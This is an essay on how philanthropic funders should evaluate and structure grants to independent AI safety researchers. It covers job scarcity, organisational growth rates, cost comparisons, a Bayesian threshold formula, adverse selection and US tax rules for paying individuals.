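A low acceptance rate may only mean that more weak candidates are applying, so it doesn't prove that an employer or programme is turning away strong people or that those it accepts are any better. One critic of Kidd's essay thought the typical MATS participant had become less suited to AI safety as the rounds grew, and said that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all risen. Someone who had attended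 two of the rounds thought the later one was slightly weaker overall, though it had fewer very poor participants. If informed people disagree this much about the participants who were accepted, a funder shouldn't put much weight on a rejection.

But the same rejection can be strong evidence about q. If every suitable employer has turned an applicant down this year, they have almost no chance of taking such a job this year, however able they are. An applicant who hasn't applied anywhere is harder to judge. Unless something obvious rules out employment, the funder could ask them to apply to two or three organisations first.

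### How fast organisations can grow

In the 2020 session, Gleave estimated that most organisations, at least in AI safety, could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring people adequately. At that rate, an institute with ten researchers would hire one to three people a year. A larger pool of applicants would help it choose better people but wouldn't necessarily lead it to hire more.

He thought new research fields were especially hard to expand because the only successful ways he had seen of teaching research resembled apprenticeships. Technology start-ups can grow quickly because they don't have to teach each new employee to program. Research organisations could use assistants and advice between peers to free up senior staff, but he doubted that this would more than double their growth rate. A participant replied that other kinds of organisation could grow much faster, such as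 an engineering group that managed data on biological risks. The participant could imagine spending $10 million to $100 million a year on organisations like that. That may be right, but such a group would have little use for many of the people who apply for research grants.

Gleave expected that sustained growth of 10% to 30% would eventually outstrip growth in the supply of talented people. His median guess was that this would happen within three to seven years, between December 2023 and December 2027. He saw the LTFF's grants to individuals partly as a stopgap, and expected their share of its grants to decline.

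Even if the forecast is correct and jobs grow faster than the number of suitable people, the shortage of jobs won't end immediately. Suppose there are 100 jobs and 300 suitable people, and jobs grow by 20% a year while the number of people grows by 10%. It would take about 13 years for jobs to outnumber people.

The best available figures on employment are rough. A count published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025 found about 620 people doing technical AI safety work at organisations and research groups. The same writer had estimated 300 in 2022. That is growth of about 27% a year, near the top of the range Gleave gave for a single organisation. But about 243 of the 620 worked in places that had started in 2023 or later, so if both figures are right, the older organisations grew from 300 people to 377, or only about 8% a year.

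That 8% could easily be wrong. The writer estimated staff numbers from websites and listed one organisation twice. A member of one university centre said the centre had about 18 people, not the 10 counted. The count includes only 40 people at Anthropic, and another 60 there would raise the growth rate of the older organisations to about 13%. Still, the figures give no reason to think existing organisations have grown much faster than Gleave expected, and they suggest that new organisations created most of the additional jobs.

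MATS's acceptance rate fell while its rounds were getting bigger, so applications must have grown faster than places. Job prospects for its graduates seem to have improved. In 2023 Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS participants to find jobs immediately afterwards, and thought the field wasn't close to that. In 2026 MATS reported a much higher figure, 80%, for its earlier graduates, although many of them had had years to find a job and some may be working independently.

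The shortage therefore seems to have moved to an earlier stage. People who complete a respected training programme now have a good chance of finding work, but far more people are competing to enter one. Gleave's forecast may have been right for the first group but badly wrong for the second. A funder should probably assume a fairly high q for a recent MATS graduate and a low one for most of the roughly 2,000 people MATS turned down in summer 2026.

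### Money in search of organisations

An increase in funding may soon change these estimates. EA Funds justifies its Transformative AI Fund partly by citing Nan Ransohoff's forecast that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. She expects donors to spend much of the early money on making the transition to advanced AI go well. If a research post costs $200,000, as in Fay's example, 1% of the lower figure would pay for 1,850 posts, about three times the number of people in the 2025 count. A shortage of supervisors would then limit hiring long before a shortage of money did.

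The fund hopes its early grants will create organisations that can absorb this money. It argues that the number of people who try to found one depends partly on how risky the attempt is, since most of them have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. Ransohoff also thinks the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately affect whether the field is large enough in time.

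This is plausible, but it comes from a fund that is asking for donations. The forecast is about what rich people intend to give, and they may give less, later or to other causes. A new institute also needs experienced researchers, and if it hires them from existing institutes, it adds little to the total supervision available.

People who know grantmaking well also disagree about what limits spending. A former Coefficient Giving employee estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and said that good proposals had been rejected or delayed as a result. In the closing statement that EA Funds published for the LTFF, Parikh doubted that evaluators' time was the largest bottleneck. He was more concerned about the field's ability to notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them.

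If money creates posts faster than suitable people appear, q will rise and R will fall. Grants for independent work will become less valuable for employable applicants, but not for those who can't move or can't work for anyone. A funder who estimated these numbers in 2024 should estimate them again.

### A doctorate as the alternative

EA Funds lists a doctorate among the safer options people choose when they can't get a grant in time. A funder can also pay for the degree. According to *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think*, the LTFF would have been very excited to fund more academic scholarships.

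In 2020 Gleave thought the degree was probably the best way to absorb most of the additional junior people. They could study any AI topic on which they could get good mentoring, then move to more useful work after graduating. This might expand the field faster than organisations could by hiring at 10% to 30% a year, but only after a delay of three to five years. The delay matters more now, because someone who starts in 2027 will finish between 2030 and 2032, too late to be much use to a funder who expects the most important decisions about AI before then. In reply to Gleave, a participant agreed that many graduate programmes in AI were decent, but thought that degrees in philosophy, biology and some areas of economics could be slow and demotivating, and occasionally caused serious psychological problems.

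In the discussion under Jonas Vollmer's *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (2021), the commenter who had cited Sempere's review replied to the LTFF manager who had called independent research a trap for certain people. The commenter argued that graduate school is even more likely to waste talent and make people miserable, and that it lasts five to ten times as long. A funder who hesitates over a six-month or one-year grant should therefore hesitate much more over a doctorate.

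The manager replied that the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the commitment, because many people leave a doctorate when it doesn't suit them. The commenter accepted this. If either path has a 40% chance of being a bad fit, a one-year grant wastes an average of 0.4 years. A five-year doctorate wastes an average of 2 years, five times as much, if everyone stays to the end, but only 0.6 years, one and a half times as much, if those who are unhappy leave after 18 months.

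The reply is persuasive for people who can leave easily, but less so for a foreign student whose visa depends on the degree, or for someone who would see leaving as a public failure. The commenter suggested telling independent researchers that they could also stop early and return the remaining money, and the manager thought the LTFF had done this a few times.

A doctorate looks best for somebody young who needs training and has found a supervisor interested in their topic. Without such a supervisor, the student would have many of the problems of an independent researcher and would also face some of a university's incentives. The degree makes much less sense for an experienced researcher who needs a year to finish one piece of work.

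### More organisations or looser networks

If the field has too few places, a funder can also try to create some. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and he acknowledged that this biased him. In Apollo's first hiring round, far more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could employ, and he thought the rejected ones could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were twice as many suitable people as posts if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

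He saw independent research as a temporary solution for a few people, since most people prefer a team and a steady job. He also thought little would be lost if an organisation failed, because its staff would have learned useful skills and could apply elsewhere. He suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover everything from salaries to computing power. At those rates, a place in a new group costs one to three times the LTFF's estimate for a year of independent work.

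A reader of Hobbhahn's essay objected that anyone capable of founding an organisation could be a senior manager in an existing one. Large organisations tend to grow by about the same percentage as small ones, so they add more jobs. Hobbhahn answered that existing organisations were hiring too slowly for such a person to build a team quickly, and might not want that person's research plan. One of Kidd's critics noted that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already hire a great many people, but thought the results would often be quite bad.

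Other objections concern who becomes a founder. One of Kidd's readers warned that founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, and struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without a highly experienced founder. Another asked whether Apollo had anyone that experienced when it started. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, told Hobbhahn that new organisations often brought complications, particularly if their founders were young. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training.

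The 2025 count gives both sides some support. It lists 30 organisations and research groups that started in 2023 or later, so founding one is possible. But five of them employ 144 of the 243 people working across all 30, and the other 25 average about four each. Most new organisations create few jobs, and a funder would have to back many to get one that creates dozens.

Linda Linsefors, who took part in the Long-Term Future Fund's session in 2020, doubted that organisations would ever keep up with the number of people who wanted to join the field. She also thought that fierce competition for jobs was unhealthy because it would lead people to optimise for whatever advanced their careers. She preferred a looser structure based on personal connections instead of formal employment, and expected it to grow more flexibly. She and others were already experimenting with how to build one.

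Networks are cheap and don't need a founder who can manage staff. They can also reach people who can't move, which a new institute in London or Berkeley can't do unless it hires remotely. The research on scientists who lost collaborators suggests that contact with a few people who think about the same problems matters more than having eminent colleagues nearby. But a network doesn't pay salaries or sponsor visas, and nobody in it has a duty to read a beginner's drafts. Linsefors's approach therefore suits trained researchers better than people who are still learning to do research, who probably make up most of the applicants that MATS and similar programmes turn away.

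The two proposals are closer in practice than they sound. Linsefors described an organisation as a "crystalized collaboration" of former independent researchers. Hobbhahn advised would-be founders to start with two to five people on independent funding, work together for half a year, and disband without hard feelings if it didn't go well. So when several applicants who can't find jobs want to work on related problems, a funder could introduce them to one another before deciding on each grant separately.

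## Setting the bar for an independent applicant

After estimating what an applicant would do without a grant, a funder has to decide how good the proposal must be. Gleave's higher bar for independent research could mean that the funder expects the applicant to produce less, demands stronger evidence, or requires more value per dollar. Any of these can be justified, but the funder needs to know which one it is using, because it can easily penalise an applicant twice for the same reason.

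### Counting one disadvantage twice

Suppose a funder makes a grant only if it expects at least 1.5 units of value per $100,000 (the units in this section are invented). An applicant who would produce 2 units at an institute asks for $100,000 to work alone for a year. The funder thinks people produce 20% less when they work alone, so it expects 1.6 units, which is above the threshold. If it then also raises the threshold for independent applicants by 20%, to 1.8, because people get less done alone, it counts the same disadvantage twice and turns the applicant down.

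If the funder only lowers its estimate, it will support anyone who could produce at least 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875 units at an institute. If it also raises the threshold to 1.8, it will support only those who could produce at least 1.8 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25. It would set that higher standard if it thought working alone reduced people's output by a third, but it thinks the reduction is only a fifth.

A committee can deduct twice without noticing if its members mark applicants down for being independent and the chair then requires a higher average score to fund them. Gleave's remark doesn't show that he made this mistake. If he scored people and ideas without considering where the work would happen, a higher threshold was a rough way of making the deduction once.

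### Costs that the estimate leaves out

Working alone can also have drawbacks that don't appear in an estimate of this year's output. A funder can mark an applicant down for these without counting anything twice.

The most serious is harm to the grantee. The LTFF manager who called independent research a trap for certain people was worried about bad experiences as well as wasted talent. A bad year working alone can leave someone discouraged and with little to show an employer, so the loss continues after the grant ends. Suppose the grantee has a 20% chance of losing half a year of useful work later on. The expected loss is a tenth of a year, or 0.16 units for someone who produces 1.6 a year.

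But this risk varies a lot between people. Someone who has worked alone happily for two years faces much less risk than a graduate who has never finished a project, yet a uniform margin would treat them alike. The funder should also count only the harm that the grant adds, since a year of failed job applications is discouraging too.

Weak work can dilute a field, because readers spend time on it and outsiders may judge the field by it. This is why Gleave preferred ten slightly better researchers to eleven slightly worse ones with the same total output. The lost reading time is probably small. If 200 people each spend 20 minutes on a weak paper, they lose about 67 hours, or 3% of a 2,000-hour working year. The effect on who joins the field could be larger but is much harder to estimate. This argument applies to weak work from any source, and a weak report from a well-known institute may waste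 more people's time. Independent researchers differ mainly in having no manager who can stop a bad draft from going out.

The cost of evaluating proposals is easier to calculate. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), a question session with the LTFF's managers, Habryka said that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. It paid out about $10 million in 2022, so the average grant was about $40,000. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the fund spent about 12 hours for every grant it made, including time on proposals it rejected. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $1,200, or 3% of the average grant.

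Evaluation time matters more when evaluators are scarce, because they could have spent it on other proposals. But a $40,000 grant to an organisation can take just as long to check, so this is mostly a reason to discount small grants rather than independent ones. The main difference is that an organisation chooses and manages its own researchers, which saves the funder some work.

Grants to individuals can require extra legal work, which was one of Parikh's reasons for closing the LTFF. In the statement EA Funds published, he grouped them with grants to companies and to work close to policy advocacy, and wrote that many grants in this group took disproportionate time, but he gave no figures. He understood that EA Funds and the Centre were improving their processes so that the successor fund would have less trouble with such grants.

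A funder with this problem should add the extra cost to the cost of the grant. If the extra legal work cost $5,000, for example, a $40,000 grant would be 12.5% more expensive, but a $100,000 grant only 5% more expensive. A flat percentage margin for all independent applicants would therefore be too low for small grants and too high for large ones, and it would be out of date as soon as the paperwork improved.

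### What a year of research costs in each setting

The bar is about value per dollar, so a funder that allows for an independent researcher's lower output must also allow for their lower cost. A researcher who produces 60% as much independently as they would in an organisation is equally good value if the grant is 60% of the full cost of the post. The break-even ratio is the cost of the grant divided by the full cost of the post. The grant buys more per dollar if the researcher's independent output, as a share of their output in the organisation, is above this ratio.

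The LTFF estimated in late 2024 that a year of independent work costs about $100,000. Recent costs at organisations are harder to find, because few publish their budget and staff numbers together. Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, gives both in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Its 2026 budget is $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16.02 if it can expand. That is about $317,000 a person, or $318,000 with the expansion. The expansion would add about 3.1 staff for $1 million, so an additional person would cost roughly as much as an existing one.

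Salary is only part of an organisation's costs. In Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025), core operations account for $1.915 million of an estimated $5.75 million in spending for 2025. That is a third of the total, or about 50 cents for every dollar its research departments spend. At this ratio, an independent researcher on a $100,000 stipend would cost about $150,000 if an organisation employed them at the same pay. The ratio may overstate the cost of supporting research, because Rethink Priorities also helps outside projects with their operations.

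| Full cost of the post | Where the figure comes from | Break-even ratio for a $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | The same pay plus overheads at Rethink Priorities' ratio | 67% |
| $200,000 | The invented institute in Fay's example | 50% |
| $317,000 | Forethought's baseline budget per member of staff | 32% |

At Forethought's cost per person, an independent researcher who produced 60% as much would be equally good value on a grant of about $190,000, nearly twice the LTFF's figure. But Forethought is only one organisation, and the calculation could be wrong in either direction. Its staff total includes people who aren't researchers. If only 9 of the 12.93 were, the cost per researcher would be about $456,000 and the ratio 22%. The budget also pays for activities besides research, such as fellowships and events. If a quarter of it went on those, the cost per member of staff would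 fall to about $238,000 and the ratio would rise to 42%.

The $100,000 may also understate what an independent researcher costs. It might not cover computing or travel, and it leaves out the unpaid time of informal mentors. Linch, by then one of the LTFF's managers, said its normal policy was to pay 70% of what a grantee could earn elsewhere, so someone with a $100,000 stipend gives up about $43,000. If the funder counts that as a cost, the ratio at Forethought's figure becomes 45%. Part of the gap also reflects seniority, because many first-time applicants would not command a senior research fellow's pay. The fairest comparison therefore uses the cost of employing the particular applicant.

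A funder can use the ratio to see which setting gives more per dollar, but when one person could work in either, it should compare the extra cost with the extra output. Take a researcher who would produce 1 unit at an institute and 0.6 alone. The institute costs $217,000 more and adds 0.4 units, or about $540,000 per extra unit. A funder that can buy a unit elsewhere for $300,000 should make the independent grant and spend the difference elsewhere, while one with so much money that its next best project costs $600,000 a unit should fund the institute post. If the philanthropic money that EA Funds expects arrives, organisations will become a better use of it even if they are no cheaper or more productive than today.

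### How strong an application has to look

All of this assumes that the funder knows what the applicant will produce. In reality it sees a proposal, some earlier work and perhaps a reference, and has to combine them with what it knows about similar applicants. A standard way to do this is

estimated value = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior mean

The signal is how valuable the project would be if the funder took the application at face value. The prior mean is the average value of projects by applicants of this kind. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how far the funder should trust this application instead of falling back on the average. To find the signal needed to reach a threshold T, rearrange the formula:

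signal needed = (T − (1 − w) × prior mean) ÷ w

Suppose two people each ask for $100,000. One would work on a project at a university that already pays for their office and supervision, and the other would work alone. The threshold for funding is 1.5 for both. Applicants embedded in an organisation are worth 1.0 on average, and independent applicants are worth 0.8.

| Applicant | Prior mean | w | Signal needed |
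|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Independent, with a noisier application | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.55 |
| Independent, from a group whose quality varies more | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.97 |

An independent applicant needs a stronger application to meet the same threshold because independent researchers do worse on average. A funder that already accounts for this lower average and then asks for still more proof because of it counts the same disadvantage twice.

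The weight depends on how much applicants really differ and how much error there is in the signal:

w = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, w is 0.5. If the error variance is one and a half times the variance in quality, w falls to 0.4. This could easily happen if an independent applicant has no recent manager and has published little. A brilliant proposal might then reflect luck or good writing more than ability, so the funder should be more sceptical of it. If the variance in quality is one and a half times the error variance, w rises to 0.6. An outstanding application is then more likely to come from an outstanding person, and the funder can accept a slightly weaker signal than it needs from the embedded applicant. With these averages, the funder needs equally strong signals from both applicants when w for the independent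 applicant is about 0.58.

Funders can raise w by getting better information. Linch told unsuccessful applicants that selection for jobs and universities was often extremely noisy, and he saw few reasons to think the fund did better. He said two or three people rated each application. Habryka said that one manager usually evaluated an application and the chair then did a quick check. Daniel Eth said that larger grants and those close to the threshold received more attention.

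If one person's judgement gives a w of 0.4, averaging it with a second, equally good and independent judgement raises w to 0.57, which lowers the signal the applicant needs from 2.55 to about 2.03. But two managers who read the same proposal will make many of the same mistakes, so a call to someone who has supervised the applicant is probably worth more than a third reader.

### Looking for rare successes

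EA Funds expects most of its Transformative AI Fund's grants to have little or no effect, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. Estimates from people who evaluate researchers give some support to this skewed picture. In the session by Linch and colleagues, Eth guessed that a decent number of people were worth ten times as much as an alignment researcher who was barely worth funding, and that a hundred times as much was rare but not unimaginable. Lauro Langosco, another manager, estimated how much money in 2028 would be worth as much as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. His 90% range was $500,000 to $10 million, and he stressed that it depended a lot on the researcher.

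When quality varies this much, w should be high, because an application can reveal more real difference. But if the signal also gets noisier in proportion, w doesn't rise at all. Nor does high variation always justify a lower evidence requirement for independent applicants, because a group can vary a lot when it contains many failures. Lone inventors, for example, produced more very poor inventions but fewer breakthroughs.

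The formula is exact only when quality and errors follow a bell curve, and a bell curve underestimates the chance of extreme success. A funder looking for such successes can check its answer by calculating a project's expected value directly. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of producing 50 units and would otherwise produce 0.3. Its expected value is about 1.29, below the threshold of 1.5. At 3%, the expected value is about 1.79, which is above the threshold. No application can show whether the chance is 2% or 3%, but the funder can ask what a major success would look like and whether the applicant has already had an unusual idea that turned out to be right. Those answers are more useful for judging the chance of a major success than evidence that the applicant will reliably finish something modest.

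The size of the possible harm matters too. A member of Manifund's team argued that longtermist funding resembles early investment in start-ups, where missing one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures. In his example of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them yields +600. If two are worth +1,000 and three −1,000, funding all of them yields −1,000, and careful selection becomes essential. He thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Another participant replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant might support someone who handles dangerous information badly.

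This gives funders a good reason to demand more evidence from some independent applicants. A biologist working alone may have no one to stop them from publishing something unwise, so a funder should want to know a great deal about their judgement. The argument hardly applies to someone proving theorems about decision-making.

### Applicants whom other funders have turned down

Several other funders may have considered a proposal before it reaches a given funder. If they knew more than this funder and took the best projects, the ones that remain will be worse than they look, a problem economists call adverse selection.

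Suppose 200 applications look equally good on paper, but 40 of the applicants have a serious problem that emerges only when somebody makes enquiries. A well-informed funder finds all 40 and supports 100 of the others. The next funder sees the remaining 100, of which 40% have a hidden problem, up from 20% in the original pool. If the first funder had enough money for 140, the next would see only 60, and two thirds would have the problem. So an unfunded project is most likely to have a hidden problem when well-informed funders have plenty of money.

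If the sound projects are worth an average of 1.0 and the others are worth nothing, the prior mean falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the first case. With a w of 0.5, the signal needed rises from 2.2 to 2.4. In the second case, the prior mean falls to 0.33, and the signal needed rises to 2.67.

One LTFF manager described some real rejections, with the details changed. An academic had presented a common line of research as new, and the manager learned this only by finding a scientist in a neighbouring field. Other applicants had received an earlier grant and produced nothing, not even a negative result or an explanation. Several had produced work too mediocre to justify further money, perhaps the most common reason on the list. In a few cases there was credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or invented data. Many of these projects later got money from other funders or private donors.

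Funders rarely publish such reasons. The information may be private, the explanation takes time to write, and public criticism of an unsuccessful applicant can seem cruel. Some donors also assume that a larger fund has approved a project when it hasn't. Another LTFF manager spoke to several donors who had supported projects because they were confident that the LTFF would fund them and thought they could act faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

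References correct for adverse selection when they reveal what the earlier funder knew. The funder can ask applicants where else they have applied, what happened, and whether it may contact the people who decided. This takes very little effort, yet the manager who described the rejections said that other funders often don't think to ask. If the earlier funder had only run out of money, the new funder has no reason to lower the prior mean. If the earlier funder had found a problem, the new funder can judge how much it matters for this project. References are much less useful when the applicant has chosen all of them, or when the people who know about the problem have promised to keep it confidential.

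A project can lack funding without having been rejected. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy and chaired the LTFF in 2023, estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Her colleagues there were very short of time, so she advised against drawing strong conclusions about projects that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. Caution can also be wasteful. In one of the anonymised cases, a manager was still investigating some worrying signs when another funder paid for the project, and none of the worries came true.

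Employers also select among independent applicants, many of whom have been turned down for jobs. If the prior mean of 0.8 comes from the record of past independent grantees, it already reflects such rejections, because many of those grantees had also failed to find jobs. The funder should lower it further only for an applicant who has done unusually badly with employers, or about whom employers know something specific.

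Lightcone Commons may reduce the problem because several funders consider the same projects at the same time. EA Funds reported that, where applicants allowed it, nearly all the LTFF's applications had been shared there. But funders who share information can also share mistakes, and an applicant they all misjudge has fewer other funders to apply to.

### What funders have asked for

The criteria that LTFF managers have described mostly address different parts of the calculation. Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. That is mainly evidence about what the applicant would do without the grant. It is only weak evidence of how well they would work alone, because someone can show convincingly that no employer will take them and still have a poor project.

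When asked about junior applicants who wanted to do independent research on AI governance, Linch said he looked for experience of fairly independent research and access to high-quality mentors. He thought these made people less likely to lose direction or become depressed. A mentor can therefore raise the expected output and reduce the risk to the grantee. Experience mainly gives the funder more reliable evidence, because the funder can see what the person did when nobody was directing them. This fits Sempere's finding that grantees who had done similar work before did better. Langosco answered the same question less specifically, saying that it depended on whether the person or the proposal seemed promising and that he didn't see many easy opportunities in that field.

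Whether an applicant is worth funding can also depend on mentorship. One AI safety researcher thought that most people who could get into a machine learning doctorate at any university would deserve an LTFF grant if they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentorship. He thought the same of a similar number of others, such as strong programmers who were less suited to academic life. But mentors had little time and gave it to the strongest candidates, which left the weakest without guidance. He didn't think the weakest were worth funding without it. He hoped that written material would eventually explain the field's main ideas well enough for people to work without frequent contact with an expert.

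The standard has also changed with the fund's finances. When the fund had more money, a typical grant just above the threshold might pay a recent graduate of a leading university to spend 6 to 12 months on a project that excited their mentor but not the fund's managers. Eth thought most of the expected benefit came from the chance that such a person would turn out to be surprisingly good at research. By September 2023 the fund was short of money, and he thought a grant like this was well below its threshold.

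In late 2024 the fund planned to make fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, and more to successful mid-career people and to those who already had some training and could do useful work immediately, "even if they'd be even more productive working for a research-oriented organization". More than two thirds of the participants in a typical MATS round applied to the fund, many with competitive proposals. The fund's plan shows that it was prepared to support people who would have done better elsewhere. That fits a threshold of value per dollar, but not a rule that only people who work best alone should get grants.

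Someone asked an LTFF manager whether three people who each fell short of the bar might get funding if they applied together with an equally good research plan. Speaking personally, the manager thought this unlikely unless the group offered something specific, such as better mentors or evidence that its members kept each other on track. The manager didn't think the fund was biased towards groups and guessed that its decisions leaned slightly against them. But the manager also thought that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways" and could imagine a group helping even when nobody could say exactly why.

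That seems the right approach for deciding between applications, since three people can share a bank account without helping each other. But it may be a little too strict about what counts as evidence. If the members have already corrected each other's work, the funder can see that in the drafts.

### Two applications

Suppose two applicants, Ines and Karl, each ask for $100,000 to work alone for a year. The threshold is 1.5 units per $100,000, and the prior mean for independent applicants is 0.8, which already accounts for the disadvantages of working alone.

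Ines has finished two research projects without a supervisor. She looks after a parent in a city with no AI safety organisation, and two remote employers rejected her in their final rounds. A researcher in her field has agreed to talk to her for an hour each week. Another funder turned her down and, when asked, said it had spent its budget. Her former supervisor and a specialist who has used her work both support the proposal. The funder considering her proposal puts the signal at 2.4 and w at 0.6.

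Karl is a recent graduate with an ambitious, beautifully written proposal, which the funder initially rates at 3.0. He has never completed a project alone and has no mentor. A previous funder reports, with his permission, that he produced nothing from a six-month grant and only partly explained why, so the funder lowers the signal to 2.6. Because he has so little finished work to check, the funder sets w at 0.4. Karl is also in the last round for a funded post at an institute, with about a 50% chance of getting it.

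The funder then subtracts the expected loss from the applicant not taking a job, q(E − R) in the earlier formula. Ines would produce 2.2 units in a job and the runner-up would produce 1.8, but she has only a 10% chance of finding a job. Karl would produce 2.0 units and the runner-up for his post would produce 1.6. The funder also deducts a little for the risk of later harm and allows $5,000 for legal work and evaluation.

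| Step | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Signal after references | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weight on the application | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected output from a year alone | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Expected loss from a job not taken | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Expected later harm to the grantee | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Net value | 1.67 | 1.22 |
| Full cost of the grant | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Net value per $100,000 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Decision | Fund | Decline |

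Ines gets the grant although her application looks slightly weaker. She would produce 80% as much alone as in a job, which is far above the break-even ratio at Forethought's cost per person. Paying an institute to hire her instead would cost about $212,000 more than the grant and add only 0.44 units, or 0.21 per $100,000. But if the funder had added a 10% margin to its threshold because people are less productive alone, the threshold would have been 1.65 and the funder would have turned her down.

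Karl's estimated output just clears the threshold before the other steps. The funder's uncertainty about how good he is weakens his case more than the possible loss of a job does. Even if the institute rejects him, the grant would be worth only about 1.35 per $100,000. If reliable evidence confirmed the signal of 2.6 and raised w to 0.6, the net value would be just over 1.5 per $100,000, even with the institute's post still open to him. The funder could therefore advise Karl to take the post if he gets it, and otherwise to complete a small project that a specialist can judge and then apply again.

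## Designing, reviewing and ending an independent grant

Ines has her grant, but the funder must still decide how long it lasts, what it covers besides her living costs, and who handles the money. Good terms can make up for some of the disadvantages of working alone, but a funder that buys every kind of support may pay almost as much as an employer would.

### Replacing part of an organisation

Who can afford to accept a grant depends largely on the salary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) usually pays 70% of outside earnings, which suits a single person with savings better than a parent with a mortgage. In the fund's 2020 session, Gleave said he knew people who were happy living on meal-replacement drinks and working from a laptop in bed, but that he would quickly burn out that way. A funder that asks what someone needs to work well will sometimes pay more than a flat rate, but it will lose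 fewer good people to jobs they like less.

A funder can let researchers change topic, a freedom Rethink Priorities' staff valued, without spending extra money. The contract could let the researcher change methods or questions within the same broad problem and tell the funder afterwards, but require permission to move to a different problem. The funder may then pay for work it would have turned down, which matters more for a grant to answer a specific question than for one made mainly because of the person.

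Other kinds of support have a price. The costs below are invented, for a researcher with a stipend of $100,000.

| Addition to the grant | Weakness it addresses | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| An hour a week with a named mentor | Little supervision | $5,000 |
| A desk in a shared office | Isolation and poor motivation | $6,000 |
| Two trips to conferences or institutes | Losing touch with the field | $3,000 |
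| A reserve for computing | No laboratory equipment | $6,000 |
| A host that keeps 10% of what it receives | Administration, and funders that pay only institutions | $13,300 |

The whole package brings the cost to about $133,000, so it is good value only if it raises the researcher's output by about a third. That seems unlikely for Ines, who has worked without supervision before and already has a mentor. For a beginner like Karl, a mentor alone would have to raise output by only about 5%, which is much easier to achieve.

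The contract should specify what the mentor will do, such as reading a draft each month, because a busy person who has only agreed to "advise" may never do so. The mentor shouldn't also decide on renewal, or the grantee will have a reason to hide problems from the person best able to help.

A desk in a shared office is worth paying for if the people nearby work on related problems. Otherwise it mostly helps with motivation, and some people get enough of that from a weekly call. Travel can be very cheap. Manifund's public list of grants, *Where regrantors give*, includes $900 for a student to present work at a large machine learning conference and $500 for an urgent trip to a conference in New York.

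Computing needs are harder to predict. The funder can hold the reserve itself and release it when the researcher has an experiment ready, so neither has to guess the cost a year ahead.

### Paying an individual under American law

Some funders require grants to go through an institution because of tax law. In the United States, section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes private foundations on grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes, unless the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has approved the foundation's selection procedure in advance. The regulations also require the foundation to collect a report at least once a year and to investigate if the money seems to have been spent on something else.

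Public charities, which typically raise money from many donors, don't need this approval, but the IRS expects them to keep records of whom they paid, why, and how they chose each recipient. Donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants, are taxed under section 4966 if they pay an individual directly.

Most American charities can make grants to individuals, although a participant in the LTFF's session understood that non-profits might find this difficult or impossible, while they could easily pass money to one another. A small foundation that expects to make one grant to an individual a year might reasonably decide that it's simpler to pay a host.

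A private donor can avoid most of these rules by giving their own money and not claiming a tax deduction. The LTFF occasionally recommended applicants to private donors, with the applicants' permission, when a grant was awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism to make.

### Host institutes

Besides handling money or acting as an employer, some host institutes can apply for public grants that individuals can't. In 2020 the Ronin Institute administered grants from American funders, and the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE) could receive money from some European ones. A member of IGDORE's board warned that people without a doctorate or publications might still find it hard to win academic grants.

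Employment through a host doesn't always leave the researcher better off. One American participant compared it with self-employment for their own project and found that employment was worse even before the host took its fee. Self-employment tax came to about as much as the payroll taxes on an employee, and an employee would lose a tax deduction. The participant stressed that the answer might differ with income and country, and thought an institution could be worth paying for just to avoid having to arrange insurance and taxes.

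Neither of the two best-known hosts is a safe default now. The original Ronin Institute, a New Jersey non-profit incorporated in 2012, dissolved in September 2024. In April 2025, former members founded a separate organisation in California, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). Members pay $100 a year for an email address and a community of other scholars, which may make working alone less lonely, and they may name the institute as their affiliation. RIIS 2.0 does not currently administer grants as a routine service, so a funder would need another way to pay the researcher. It also has no laboratory, ethics board, paid library access or paid administrative staff, and it states that affiliation doesn't mean it has supervised or approved anyone's research.

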